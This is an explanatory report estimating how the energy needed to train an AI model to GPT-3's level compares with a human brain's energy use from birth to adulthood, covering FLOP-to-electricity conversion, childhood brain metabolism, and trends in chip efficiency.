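# The falling energy cost of training an AI model to a fixed level, compared with the energy of a human lifetime's learning

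## The comparison and the quantities it needs

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model means adjusting it on a large body of data until it performs well, using computers that consume electricity. The energy needed to reach a given standard has fallen year after year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy and because better data and algorithms reduce the arithmetic needed. Human learning uses energy too, since a brain runs continuously on about 20 watts from birth. We can therefore ask how much more energy it takes to train a model than a person's brain uses while learning, and when the two will be equal if the decline continues.

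The usual reference point is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that its training used 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, based on the number of chips, the power each chip drew and the length of the run. A brain that draws 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 MWh, which is a provisional value for *human learning energy*, the energy a person's brain uses from birth to a stated age. GPT-3's training took about 370 times as much. The *crossing date* is the date at which the energy needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls to the human figure. Even then, the model would not necessarily match a person's abilities, since GPT-3 could write fluent text but lacked most of what a 20-year-old can do.

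### Why people make the comparison

At a summit in India in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about AI's electricity use by saying that it "also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, then added the evolution of everyone who had ever lived. The 3.5 MWh figure covers only one brain, which accounts for about 20% of the body's basal energy consumption (Spalding, 2026, *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*). Altman preferred to compare the energy a trained model needs to answer a question with the energy a person needs. That comparison covers inference, the use of a finished model, and leaves out the energy used in learning.

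A dispute about electricity underlies the exchange. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's supply, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places, and critics worry about carbon emissions and local power prices. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from data centres grew 17% that year, while total world demand grew 3%. The evidence on prices is mixed. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) notes that US states dense with data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025, while a market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a steep wholesale price rise in early 2026 to data-centre construction.

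The comparison also bears on who can train a given model. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a worrying example in which the most advanced models become good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If other developers can easily copy the methods, the computation needed to train such a model soon falls far enough for the novices to train one themselves.

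Electricity is rarely the main obstacle to training a model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3. Hardware and staff made up nearly all the rest. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would cost about $129,000, and 3.5 MWh would cost about $350. Falling training energy therefore matters to the spread of capabilities mostly as a sign that the computation is getting cheaper.

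### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called *parameters*. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A *training run* repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, on thousands of chips working in parallel, for weeks or months. The model's *pretraining loss* is its average error on unseen text after this first and largest stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction.

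The unit of work is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Researchers estimate the total for a run with a simple rule, which Cottier and colleagues also use:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. Patterson and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by six and by the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

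Recent frontier training runs use around 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times more. Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish such a run.

Some writers use "FLOPS" both for a number of operations, which is an amount of work, and for a number of operations per second, which is a speed. People make the same mistake when they confuse energy with power, the rate at which energy is used.

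### Power and energy

Physicists measure energy in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Multiplying power by time gives energy, so a device that draws one megawatt (a million watts) for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, or 3.6 billion joules.

Popular accounts often give a brain's power and a model's training energy close together, but power is a rate and energy is a total, so the two cannot be compared directly. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports almost 1,300 MWh for training GPT-3 and, some paragraphs later, 20 watts for the brain. The article's own comparison is sound because it compares the brain's 20 watts with a supercomputer's 20 megawatts, which are both measures of power. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, objects to comparing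 power with energy, noting that the two quantities "don't even have the same units". The post then compares training with the evolution of the brain. Several commenters replied that learning within one lifetime is the closer counterpart, and this report therefore measures human learning energy over one lifetime.

Converting both sides to energy changes the size of the gap considerably. The chips that trained GPT-3, with their servers and cooling, drew about 3.6 megawatts for 14.8 days.

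| | GPT-3's training run | Brain to age 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.6 MW | 20 W | about 180,000 to 1 |
| Duration | 14.8 days | 20 years | about 1 to 490 |
| Energy | 1,287 MWh | 3.5 MWh | about 370 to 1 |

The training run draws 180,000 times as much power as a brain, but the brain runs about 490 times longer, so the training run uses about 370 times as much energy. *Training energy* here means the electricity for the final training run, including servers and cooling. It excludes earlier experiments and chip manufacturing.

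### Training energy as a ratio

Two quantities determine the training energy of any model:

training energy = FLOP needed ÷ delivered efficiency

or, in symbols, E = C ÷ η. Here E is the energy in joules and C is the number of FLOP the run takes to reach the chosen level. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for *delivered efficiency*, the useful training FLOP obtained per joule of electricity entering the data centre. It depends on the chip, on the power that servers and cooling consume, and on *utilisation*, the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For GPT-3, 1,287 MWh is 4.63 × 10¹² joules, so η was about 68 billion FLOP per joule.

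The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used by itself to predict anything, but it separates two kinds of improvement. *Software progress*, the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed capability level, lowers C, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Better hardware raises η. The gains multiply, so if C fell threefold in a year and η rose by a factor of 1.4, the energy would fall by a factor of 4.2. Closing a gap of 370 therefore takes two improvements whose product is 370, such as a 37-fold cut in FLOP and a tenfold rise in efficiency. At GPT-3's efficiency, 3.5 MWh would power only about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the entire 370-fold reduction would have to come from software progress.

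Both terms change in an example from Patterson and colleagues, who compared two English-to-German translation models of equal accuracy, the Transformer (Big) and the later Evolved Transformer. In one Google data centre, training the older model took 221 kilowatt-hours on P100 graphics chips. The same computation took 40 kilowatt-hours on Google's own TPU v2 chips, a saving due entirely to η. Training the newer model on the TPUs took 30 kilowatt-hours.

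The last step, to the Evolved Transformer, cut operations by about 36% but energy by only about 25%, because the chips performed fewer operations per second while drawing almost the same power. A change in software can therefore lower both C and η, so a forecast that multiplies separate software and hardware rates may overstate the saving.

### Two opposite trends

A *fixed capability level* is a stated test score or prediction error that a model must reach, held constant while the resources needed to reach it change. The *GPT-3 level*, for example, means matching the original 175-billion-parameter model on a named set of tests. The energy needed to reach such a level is falling, while the energy used in a *frontier run*, the training run of one of the most capable models of its time, is rising. Efficiency gains contribute to both trends, because developers use the savings to train stronger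 models. Ostrovsky notes that the money and energy needed to train a model of given capability are falling rapidly, but that growth in model size outweighs the savings.

Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for frontier training has grown 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reported the same rate in 2025, along with the trends behind it. Each year, training compute was growing four- to fivefold, the energy efficiency of leading chips was improving by 40%, and training runs were getting 26% to 50% longer. Longer runs need less power because they spread the work over more days, but they don't save energy. Energy use therefore grows faster than power, rising roughly threefold a year (four to five divided by 1.4).

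Comparing two individual models gives nearly the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 310,000 MWh to train, about 240 times as much as GPT-3. Over the five years between the two models, that is a threefold rise per year. The Grok 4 estimate rests largely on vague public statements from xAI, but an error of a factor of two would still leave the yearly rate between 2.6 and 3.4.

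Training GPT-3 used as much energy as about 370 human brains use from birth to age 20, and training Grok 4 used as much as nearly 90,000. AI training is moving away from the energy of human learning if we follow the largest models, but toward it if we follow the energy needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A fall in energy per unit of capability also doesn't imply that total electricity use will fall. The IEA reports that energy per AI task is dropping at a rate unprecedented in energy history, but still expects data-centre consumption to double by 2030.

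Researchers who study software progress make a similar distinction. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "catch-up" to mean the fall in the compute needed to match a performance level that some model has already reached. It estimates this fall at 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold in earlier work on pretraining. Researchers can observe catch-up directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because they must estimate how well older methods would have performed with today's compute.

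Catch-up may also be the faster of the two. Later developers know that the level can be reached, and they can use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of an existing, usually stronger, model. A distilled model takes less energy to train partly because it builds on an earlier, more energy-intensive run, and its energy total does not include that run's electricity.

### Steps of the estimate

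An estimate of the crossing date needs the following steps, in this order:

1. Set the human figure, by deciding what energy to count and up to what age.
2. Convert training FLOP into electricity, using the delivered efficiency of real training runs.
3. Find models that have matched GPT-3, or its smaller predecessor GPT-2, and calculate the energy that each took. This shows how much of the gap developers have already closed.
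4. Measure the yearly rate of software progress, which governs how fast C falls.
5. Check whether that rate holds at GPT-3's scale. Some improvements are *scale-dependent gains*, whose size changes with the amount of training compute, so a rate from very large runs may not apply to smaller ones.
6. Add the energy spent outside the final run, including experiments and any stronger model used for distillation.
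7. Compare how many examples a model and a person learn from, and the energy each spends per example. A model may use little energy per word and still need far more words.
8. Combine the rates, project training energy forward from the most recent measured model, and find the range of dates at which it meets the human figure.

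## How much energy a human brain uses while learning

The figure of 20 watts comes from the food energy that a brain uses in a day. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives about 415 kilocalories a day for an adult brain weighing 1,400 grams, or 23% of what the whole body uses. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie and 86,400 seconds per day, that is 20.1 watts. A brain running at 20 watts uses 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a year, 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in twenty years, and 5.3 MWh in thirty.

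The same percentages imply that the whole body uses about 1,800 kilocalories a day, or 87 watts. If we round this up to 100 watts, the body uses 17.5 MWh by age 20.

These totals assume constant power from birth, which is too high for newborns and too low for young children. A newborn's brain weighs about 400 grams and uses 120 kilocalories a day, less than 6 watts. By age four or five, a child's brain uses more energy than an adult's.

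### Brain energy by age

The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues published the best-known measurements of the childhood peak in the brain's energy use in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. They combined data on brain volume with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive sugar to estimate how much glucose the brain takes up. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), the brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, at twice the adult amount. At age four, it is equivalent to 66% of the energy the whole body uses at rest. Kuzawa attributes the peak to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which are most numerous at about that age.

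In absolute terms, the brain's glucose use peaks at 146 grams a day for girls and 167 for boys, according to *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022). Burning a gram of glucose completely releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so the brain's peak power is between 26 and 30 watts.

The data behind these figures are thin. Researchers can't expose healthy children to radiation just to measure their brains, so Kuzawa's team used old scans of 29 children, according to Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid’s energy*. Doctors had suspected a brain disorder in each child, but all turned out to be healthy. Aronoff and colleagues avoided radiation by measuring blood flow to the brain with magnetic resonance imaging. Among 42 children aged up to 12, flow peaked at 5.6 years, and they calculated a peak glucose use of 143 grams a day. The timing in this later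 study supports the 2014 result with a different sample and method, although Kuzawa was an author of both. The amount is weaker support because the conversion from blood flow to glucose comes from an older study of anaesthetised children.

Gene activity follows a similar course. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* finds that the genes involved in the brain's main energy-producing processes are most active in childhood.

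We can calculate how much the peak changes the 20-year total by multiplying glucose use per gram at each age by the mass of the brain, converting to energy, and adding up the years. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018) tabulates glucose use by age from the PET scans, in micromoles (millionths of a mole) per gram of brain per minute. A micromole of glucose releases about 2.8 joules when fully burned. From ages three to eight, for example, the rate is 0.481 and the brain weighs about 1,300 grams, which gives 29 watts.

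An older study measured oxygen use in nine awake children aged 3 to 11 and twelve adults. The children's brains used 2.31 micromoles per gram per minute, only 24% more than the adults' 1.86. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six of oxygen, so these rates can be converted to watts in the same way.

| Age | Brain mass | Glucose use (µmol/g/min) | Power, from glucose | Power, from oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
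| Under 1 | 700 g | 0.204 | 7 W | 7 W |
| 1–2 | 1,000 g | 0.274 | 13 W | 13 W |
| 3–8 | 1,300 g | 0.481 | 29 W | 23 W |
| 9–15 | 1,400 g | 0.392 | 26 W | 22 W |
| 16–19 | 1,400 g | 0.243 | 16 W | 20 W |
| **Total to age 20** | | | **4.0 MWh** | **3.6 MWh** |

The masses for the first three years are rough interpolations. The last row uses adult rates. The oxygen column uses the glucose values before age three and the adult rate from age 12.

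The peak raises the total only modestly because low use in infancy partly offsets it. In the glucose column, an adult brain also uses only 16 watts, below the 20 watts implied by the oxygen and food-energy figures. Scaling the whole column to an adult value of 20 watts would raise the total to 5.0 MWh.

Oxygen use is probably a better measure of the brain's energy use than glucose use, because glucose that the brain turns into other molecules without burning it does not release its full energy there. Some researchers have argued that young brains use a third of their glucose this way, partly to build new connections. Benveniste and colleagues tested this by measuring lactate, the main product of unburned glucose, in the brains of 65 children. They found far too little to account for that much glucose. They also calculated that if all of it went into new tissue, a five-year-old's brain would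 gain about 1,800 grams a month, which is more than the brain weighs.

They suspect instead that the PET figures are too high. Brain cells handle the radioactive sugar differently from ordinary glucose, so researchers apply a correction factor called the lumped constant. A higher constant gives a lower estimate of glucose use. The childhood study used 0.42, but later studies of adults found 0.65 or more. With 0.65, the peak rate in childhood falls from 0.58 to 0.37 micromoles per gram per minute, close to what the oxygen measurements imply.

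Applying the correction to adults would lower their calculated rates and create a new discrepancy, because the rates calculated with the old constant already agree with measurements by other methods. If the higher constant applied only to children, and the brain drew 20 watts from age 16, the total would be about 2.9 MWh. Nobody has measured how the constant changes as people grow up.

Estimates that allow for age therefore run from 2.9 to 5.0 MWh, and the oxygen-based value of 3.6 MWh nearly matches the result for a constant 20 watts. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites an older estimate that the brain uses 44% of a five-year-old's resting energy. That is two-thirds of Kuzawa's percentage and would put the brain at 18 to 20 watts, which also fits these estimates.

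### Which energy to count

The choice of what to count matters more than the uncertainty about childhood.

| What is counted | Energy | GPT-3's training energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, all hours, to age 20 | 3.5 MWh | 370 |
| Brain, all hours, to age 30 | 5.3 MWh | 240 |
| Brain, 16 waking hours a day, to age 20 | 2.3 MWh | 550 |
| Whole body, to age 20 | 17.5 MWh | 73 |
| Changes to synapses only, to age 20 | 0.05–0.14 MWh | 9,000–28,000 |

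One reason to count the whole body's energy is that a brain can't work without a heart, lungs and a gut, and GPT-3's 1,287 MWh includes the servers and cooling that keep its chips running. But most of the body's energy goes to movement, growth and maintenance that a person would need even without learning anything. Counting only the brain isolates the organ that learns, though it slightly favors the human side by leaving out the energy used by the organs that support the brain.

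The 17.5 MWh figure is also rougher than the one for the brain. Science News reports that the brain accounts for about 43% of a four-year-old's total energy use, which implies that the whole body uses only 60 to 70 watts. *Narrative Review on Infants’ Thermoregulatory Response to Heat* reports that infants aged 9 to 15 months use about 50% more energy than adults after adjustment for lean tissue, but their bodies are so small that the total is still far below 100 watts. Active teenagers use more than 100 watts, which makes up some of the difference.

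Neither figure includes the energy used to grow and transport food. GPT-3's figure likewise includes only the electricity that reached the data centre, not the energy lost as heat in power stations.

Learning could be counted up to age 20, roughly when people finish school with a broad general education, or up to age 30, which would suit a comparison with a trained specialist such as a doctor. As far as we know, the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate during the extra decade. In *Brain aerobic glycolysis is stable during adulthood*, Duffy, Ainslie and colleagues (2026) pooled blood samples from 239 healthy adults aged 19 to 45 and found that the brain extracts the same share of oxygen and glucose from the blood at all these ages. Total use also depends on blood flow, which declines somewhat with age, so the total of 5.3 MWh by age 30 may be slightly high.

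A much younger age would be defensible for language alone. By the rates in the first table, the brain of a five-year-old who speaks fluently has used only 0.7 to 0.8 MWh. But GPT-3 could also write essays and answer questions about history, which a five-year-old cannot do.

People take in nearly all their new information while awake, so we could count only 16 hours a day, which gives 2.3 MWh. Young children sleep more than eight hours a day, which would lower the figure further. We could also count all hours, because sleep helps consolidate memories and the brain needs energy even when a person isn't learning.

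A review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues concluded that the brain uses only 5% more energy during effortful tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). For a brain that runs on 20 watts, that is one extra watt. Someone who concentrated for eight hours a day for 20 years would use about 58 kWh more than someone who rested for those hours.

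People also learn without effort, so the extra energy used in concentrating is an imperfect measure of the energy used in learning. A closer measure is the energy used for synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of synapses that stores memories. Experiments on fruit flies show that forming memories uses energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes an experiment in which researchers trained flies to form a long-term memory and then removed their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones.

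In mammals, the synaptic changes involved in learning, called plasticity, seem to use little energy. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, which models human and macaque neurons, finds that plasticity uses at most 1–10% as much energy as neurons' electrical signalling under plausible conditions. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* cites an estimate from rat data of 4.0–11.2% of the energy used for fast excitatory signals between neurons. It also reports that neurons use 75–80% of the brain's energy and that synaptic transmission accounts for 44% of that. Multiplying the second paper's three figures gives roughly 1–4% of the brain's total energy for plasticity, or 50 to 140 kWh by age 20.

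Using that figure would make the comparison inconsistent. In GPT-3's training, about a third of the operations went into making predictions and the rest into working out corrections. The 1,287 MWh covers both, along with data movement and cooling. The brain's counterpart to making predictions is perceiving and thinking, which it must do to have anything to learn from, so a consistent comparison counts all brain activity.

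### Altman's comparison and the replies

Sam Altman said that a human needs 20 years of life and food to get smart, which implies counting the whole body's energy use over that time, 17.5 MWh. On that basis, GPT-3's training used as much energy as the bodies of about 73 people use by age 20. Altman is right that human learning takes substantial energy, but training GPT-3 still took much more than one person's learning does.

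*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Altman made the remark at an event hosted by The Indian Express in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised it. Gizmodo accepted that every person, and civilisation as a whole, has used a sizable amount of energy, but objected to comparing the value of a young industry's models with that of all humanity. It also reported that the remark was received coldly online.

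That objection concerns what the energy is worth and doesn't change the arithmetic. Children also need food whether or not anyone regards them as in training, while a company can choose not to train a model. The comparison can therefore serve as a physical benchmark, but it can't show that a particular data centre is justified.

Altman also claimed that AI has probably caught up with people in the energy needed to answer a question. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman had earlier put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about a minute, so the claim is plausible for questions that take a person longer than that. But the figure predates GPT-5, and the energy per query varies with the task.

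### Counting operations instead of energy

Training GPT-3 took over 200 times as much energy as a human brain uses in about the first 32 years of life, but by one estimate only about a third as much computation. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. At that rate, a brain would perform the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years. GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

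The two comparisons disagree because the brain appears to do far more computation per joule. At 20 watts, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, while GPT-3's training achieved about 6.8 × 10¹⁰. The brain's advantage is a factor of about 740:

| | Brain, one billion seconds | GPT-3's training run | GPT-3 relative to brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | about one-third |
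| Energy | 5.6 MWh | 1,287 MWh | about 230 times |
| FLOP per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 1/740 |

If computers were as efficient as this estimate implies the brain is, GPT-3's original training run would use 1.7 MWh, about half the energy a human brain uses by age 20.

The brain's energy use has been measured, but its FLOP count is open to interpretation because neurons don't perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job. One of his methods, based on the signals passing through synapses, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, that comes to between 10²² FLOP, about 3% of GPT-3's training compute, and 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a recent frontier run. A comparison by FLOP can therefore favour either the brain or the AI model.

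Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that we may not know the brain's exact efficiency until researchers define a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They cite a calculation that imitating the brain's known computations would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation draws on the energy used by a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Carlsmith asked only how much computation would be enough to perform the same tasks as the brain.

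Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, used the lifetime total in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. The forecast combined several guesses at how much computation it would take to train such an AI. One of them, the *lifetime anchor*, assumed that training would need about as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up, with an allowance for how much less efficient human-designed systems might be. Cotra gave it about 5% of the weight, and gave more to anchors that implied longer training.

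The lifetime anchor was a way to estimate the compute needed for a system with very broad abilities, though a training run could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP without producing such a system. The crossing date concerns the energy needed to train a model to a fixed and much lower level of ability, such as GPT-3's.

### The working figure

The working figure for human learning energy is 3.5 MWh, which includes all the energy the brain uses from birth to age 20. This figure doesn't require settling the dispute over childhood glucose data, and it is within 3% of the oxygen-based total. A reasonable range is from 2.3 MWh, counting only the brain's waking hours, to 17.5 MWh, counting the whole body. These figures exclude evolution, schooling and social support.

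## Converting training compute into electricity

The electricity used by a training run is its total FLOP divided by its delivered efficiency, the FLOP it performs per joule. Delivered efficiency is several times lower than the chips' specifications imply, because chips rarely work at full speed and the equipment around them also draws power.

### The conversion formula

With delivered efficiency split into its parts, the conversion is:

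training energy = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × overhead

*Peak FLOP per joule* is a chip's maximum speed divided by its rated power. Manufacturers give the rated power as thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Overhead* is the total power the data centre draws per chip, divided by the chip's rated power. That total includes power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

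Engineers measure the overhead from cooling, lighting and electrical losses with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that this overhead adds 50% to the computing equipment's own consumption.

For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues give all the numbers that the calculation needs. OpenAI trained the model on 10,000 V100 chips from NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, but during the run each one averaged 24.6 trillion. Each chip and its share of the server drew 330 watts, and the data centre had a PUE of 1.10. The calculation has three steps:

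1. Dividing 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by 24.6 trillion FLOP per second gives 1.28 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips.
2. Multiplying by 330 watts gives 4.21 × 10¹² joules.
3. Multiplying by 1.10 gives 4.63 × 10¹² joules, which is 1,287 MWh.

A V100 is rated at 300 watts, so its peak efficiency is 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. With 20% utilisation and an overhead of 1.21 (330 ÷ 300 × 1.10), the delivered efficiency is 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule.

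OpenAI measured the speed and power, but the total energy was calculated rather than metered. The 330 watts covers memory, fans, the host processor and the server's network connection. Patterson and colleagues don't list network switches or separate storage, so the true total may be somewhat higher.

Few developers publish measured power, so Cottier and colleagues estimate it by multiplying a chip's rated power by a typical ratio of average to rated power for its manufacturer. The ratio varies a lot. Patterson and colleagues found that Google's TPU v3, rated at 450 watts, drew an average of 283 watts in training, including its share of the server's power. The V100, with its share of the server also included, drew slightly more than its rating.

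### Why peak specifications mislead

*Carbontracker* (2020) estimated that training GPT-3 took 6.8 × 10¹¹ joules, or 189 MWh, nearly seven times less than the figure from measurements. It assumed that the chips, a slightly different version of the V100, ran at their full peak of 130 trillion operations per second, drew their rated 250 watts, and sat in a building with a PUE of 1.125. Most of the error came from assuming 100% utilisation, which accounts for a factor of 5.3. Leaving out the power drawn by the rest of the server accounts for another factor of 1.3.

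Peak specifications can even give the wrong ranking of chips by efficiency. The V100's specifications imply that it does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the TPU v3, but Patterson and colleagues found that the TPU v3 did twice as much work per watt as the V100 when training large language models.

This also means that GPT-3's training was inefficient for its time. Google trained its T5 language model on TPU v3 chips in 2019, using 85.7 MWh for 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, GPT-3's computation would have taken about 660 MWh. Nearly half of its energy use therefore reflects OpenAI's hardware and software rather than the limits of 2020 technology.

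Manufacturers' headline figures need similar care. NVIDIA advertises a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency for the GB200, a chip system that followed the H100, but the test conditions are for answering queries, not training. Some peak speeds are "sparse", meaning they count operations the chip can skip when many values are zero. The lower "dense" figure applies to ordinary training.

"Utilisation" has a second meaning in studies of data centres. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that training servers have a utilisation of 80%. This figure averages periods of active training, when they count a server as almost fully utilised, with periods when it is idle or communicating. The chips in such a server might still achieve only 40% of their peak arithmetic speed. Using 80% instead of 40% in the conversion formula would then halve the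 estimated energy.

### GPT-3's computation on an H100

NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, was the standard chip for training large models for several years. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report tests of a model with GPT-3's size and design on 128 H100s. They estimated the electricity used by the whole cluster, including processors, networking, storage and cooling, and divided it by the number of tokens processed.

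With software from December 2024, each token took 3.63 joules using 16-bit numbers. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 302 MWh at that rate, less than a quarter of the original energy. With 8-bit numbers, each token took 2.46 joules, so the total would be 205 MWh. The delivered efficiencies were 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers and 4.3 × 10¹¹ with 8-bit numbers.

These figures are extrapolated from short speed tests, not measured over a complete training run. Patel and Nishball also estimated the power instead of metering it. Their figures imply that the data centre draws about 1,850 watts for each H100, a chip rated at 700 watts.

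That overhead of 2.6 is more than twice GPT-3's 1.21. Part of the difference comes from what each calculation includes, and part from the assumption that the equipment runs near its rated power. For the newer GB200, Epoch AI estimates an overhead of 2.44 at peak operation:

- The rest of the server adds 53% to the chips' power.
- Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to the total for servers.
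- Cooling and electrical losses add 40% to all of that.

The last item is probably too high for an energy calculation because it describes a building at maximum load, while energy use depends on the average load over time. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024. Using that value with Epoch AI's other two factors lowers the overhead to 2.0. If the same overhead applied to the H100, GPT-3's computation would take about 230 MWh in 16-bit numbers or 155 MWh in 8-bit.

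Lower utilisation, however, would raise the estimate. The 302 MWh figure assumes 54% of peak speed, but Meta achieved only 41% when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. At that rate, GPT-3's computation would take about 400 MWh.

### Chips, utilisation and number formats

Training GPT-3 on H100s with 8-bit numbers would take 6.3 times less energy than the original run. We can split this into four factors:

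| Change from the original run | Effect on delivered efficiency |
|---|---|
| More 16-bit operations per joule at peak | × 3.4 |
| Utilisation up from 20% to 54% | × 2.7 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | × 1.5 |
| Higher overhead | ÷ 2.2 |
| **Total** | **× 6.3** |

Utilisation contributed nearly as much as the chip itself, and much of that gain came from software. In January 2024, the same GPT-3 test on H100s achieved 34% utilisation in 16-bit numbers. By December, NVIDIA's engineers had rewritten the programs that multiply matrices and pass data between chips, and utilisation reached 54% on the same hardware. If the cluster's power stayed the same, energy per token fell by 37%.

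This source of savings can't last, because raising utilization from 54% to 100% would less than double the delivered efficiency, and no real program reaches 100%. Better cooling would save even less, because PUE can fall only from 1.145 to 1.0.

The third factor comes from storing each number in fewer bits, the zeros and ones of computer memory. A chip can multiply shorter numbers with smaller circuits and moves less data. Halving the number of bits from 16 to 8 doubles the H100's peak speed. But utilisation fell from 54% to 39.5% in the GPT-3 test, partly because faster arithmetic leaves the chip idle more of the time while data arrives. The net speedup was therefore only about 1.5 times.

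Shorter numbers are also less precise, and rounding errors can make training less effective. If a model then needs extra training to reach the same level, the higher FLOP count cancels part of the saving. Patel and Nishball's tests measured speed, not the quality of a finished model, so they can't show whether this happens.

The H100 also shows why a faster chip doesn't save energy in proportion to its speed. In 16-bit training, each H100 runs about 22 times as fast as each V100 did in training GPT-3, so 128 H100s could finish that training in 53 days. But the data centre draws about five times as much power per chip, so the energy used falls only 4.3-fold.

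### Chips of 2025 and 2026

The GB200 reached data centres in large numbers in 2025. Each chip draws 1,200 watts and has a peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 4.2 × 10¹² per joule, which is 47% more per joule than the H100. Assuming Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 and the H100's 8-bit utilisation of 39.5%, the GB200 would deliver 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and perform GPT-3's training computation using 129 MWh.

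The utilisation is an assumption. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, because its software was immature and the copper connections between its chips often failed. They expected considerable improvement by the end of that year.

For Rubin, its 2026 chip, NVIDIA specifies the power of an entire facility, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 chips. The facility has a dense peak of 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with all overhead included. At 39.5% utilisation, Rubin would deliver 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and GPT-3's computation would take 32 MWh.

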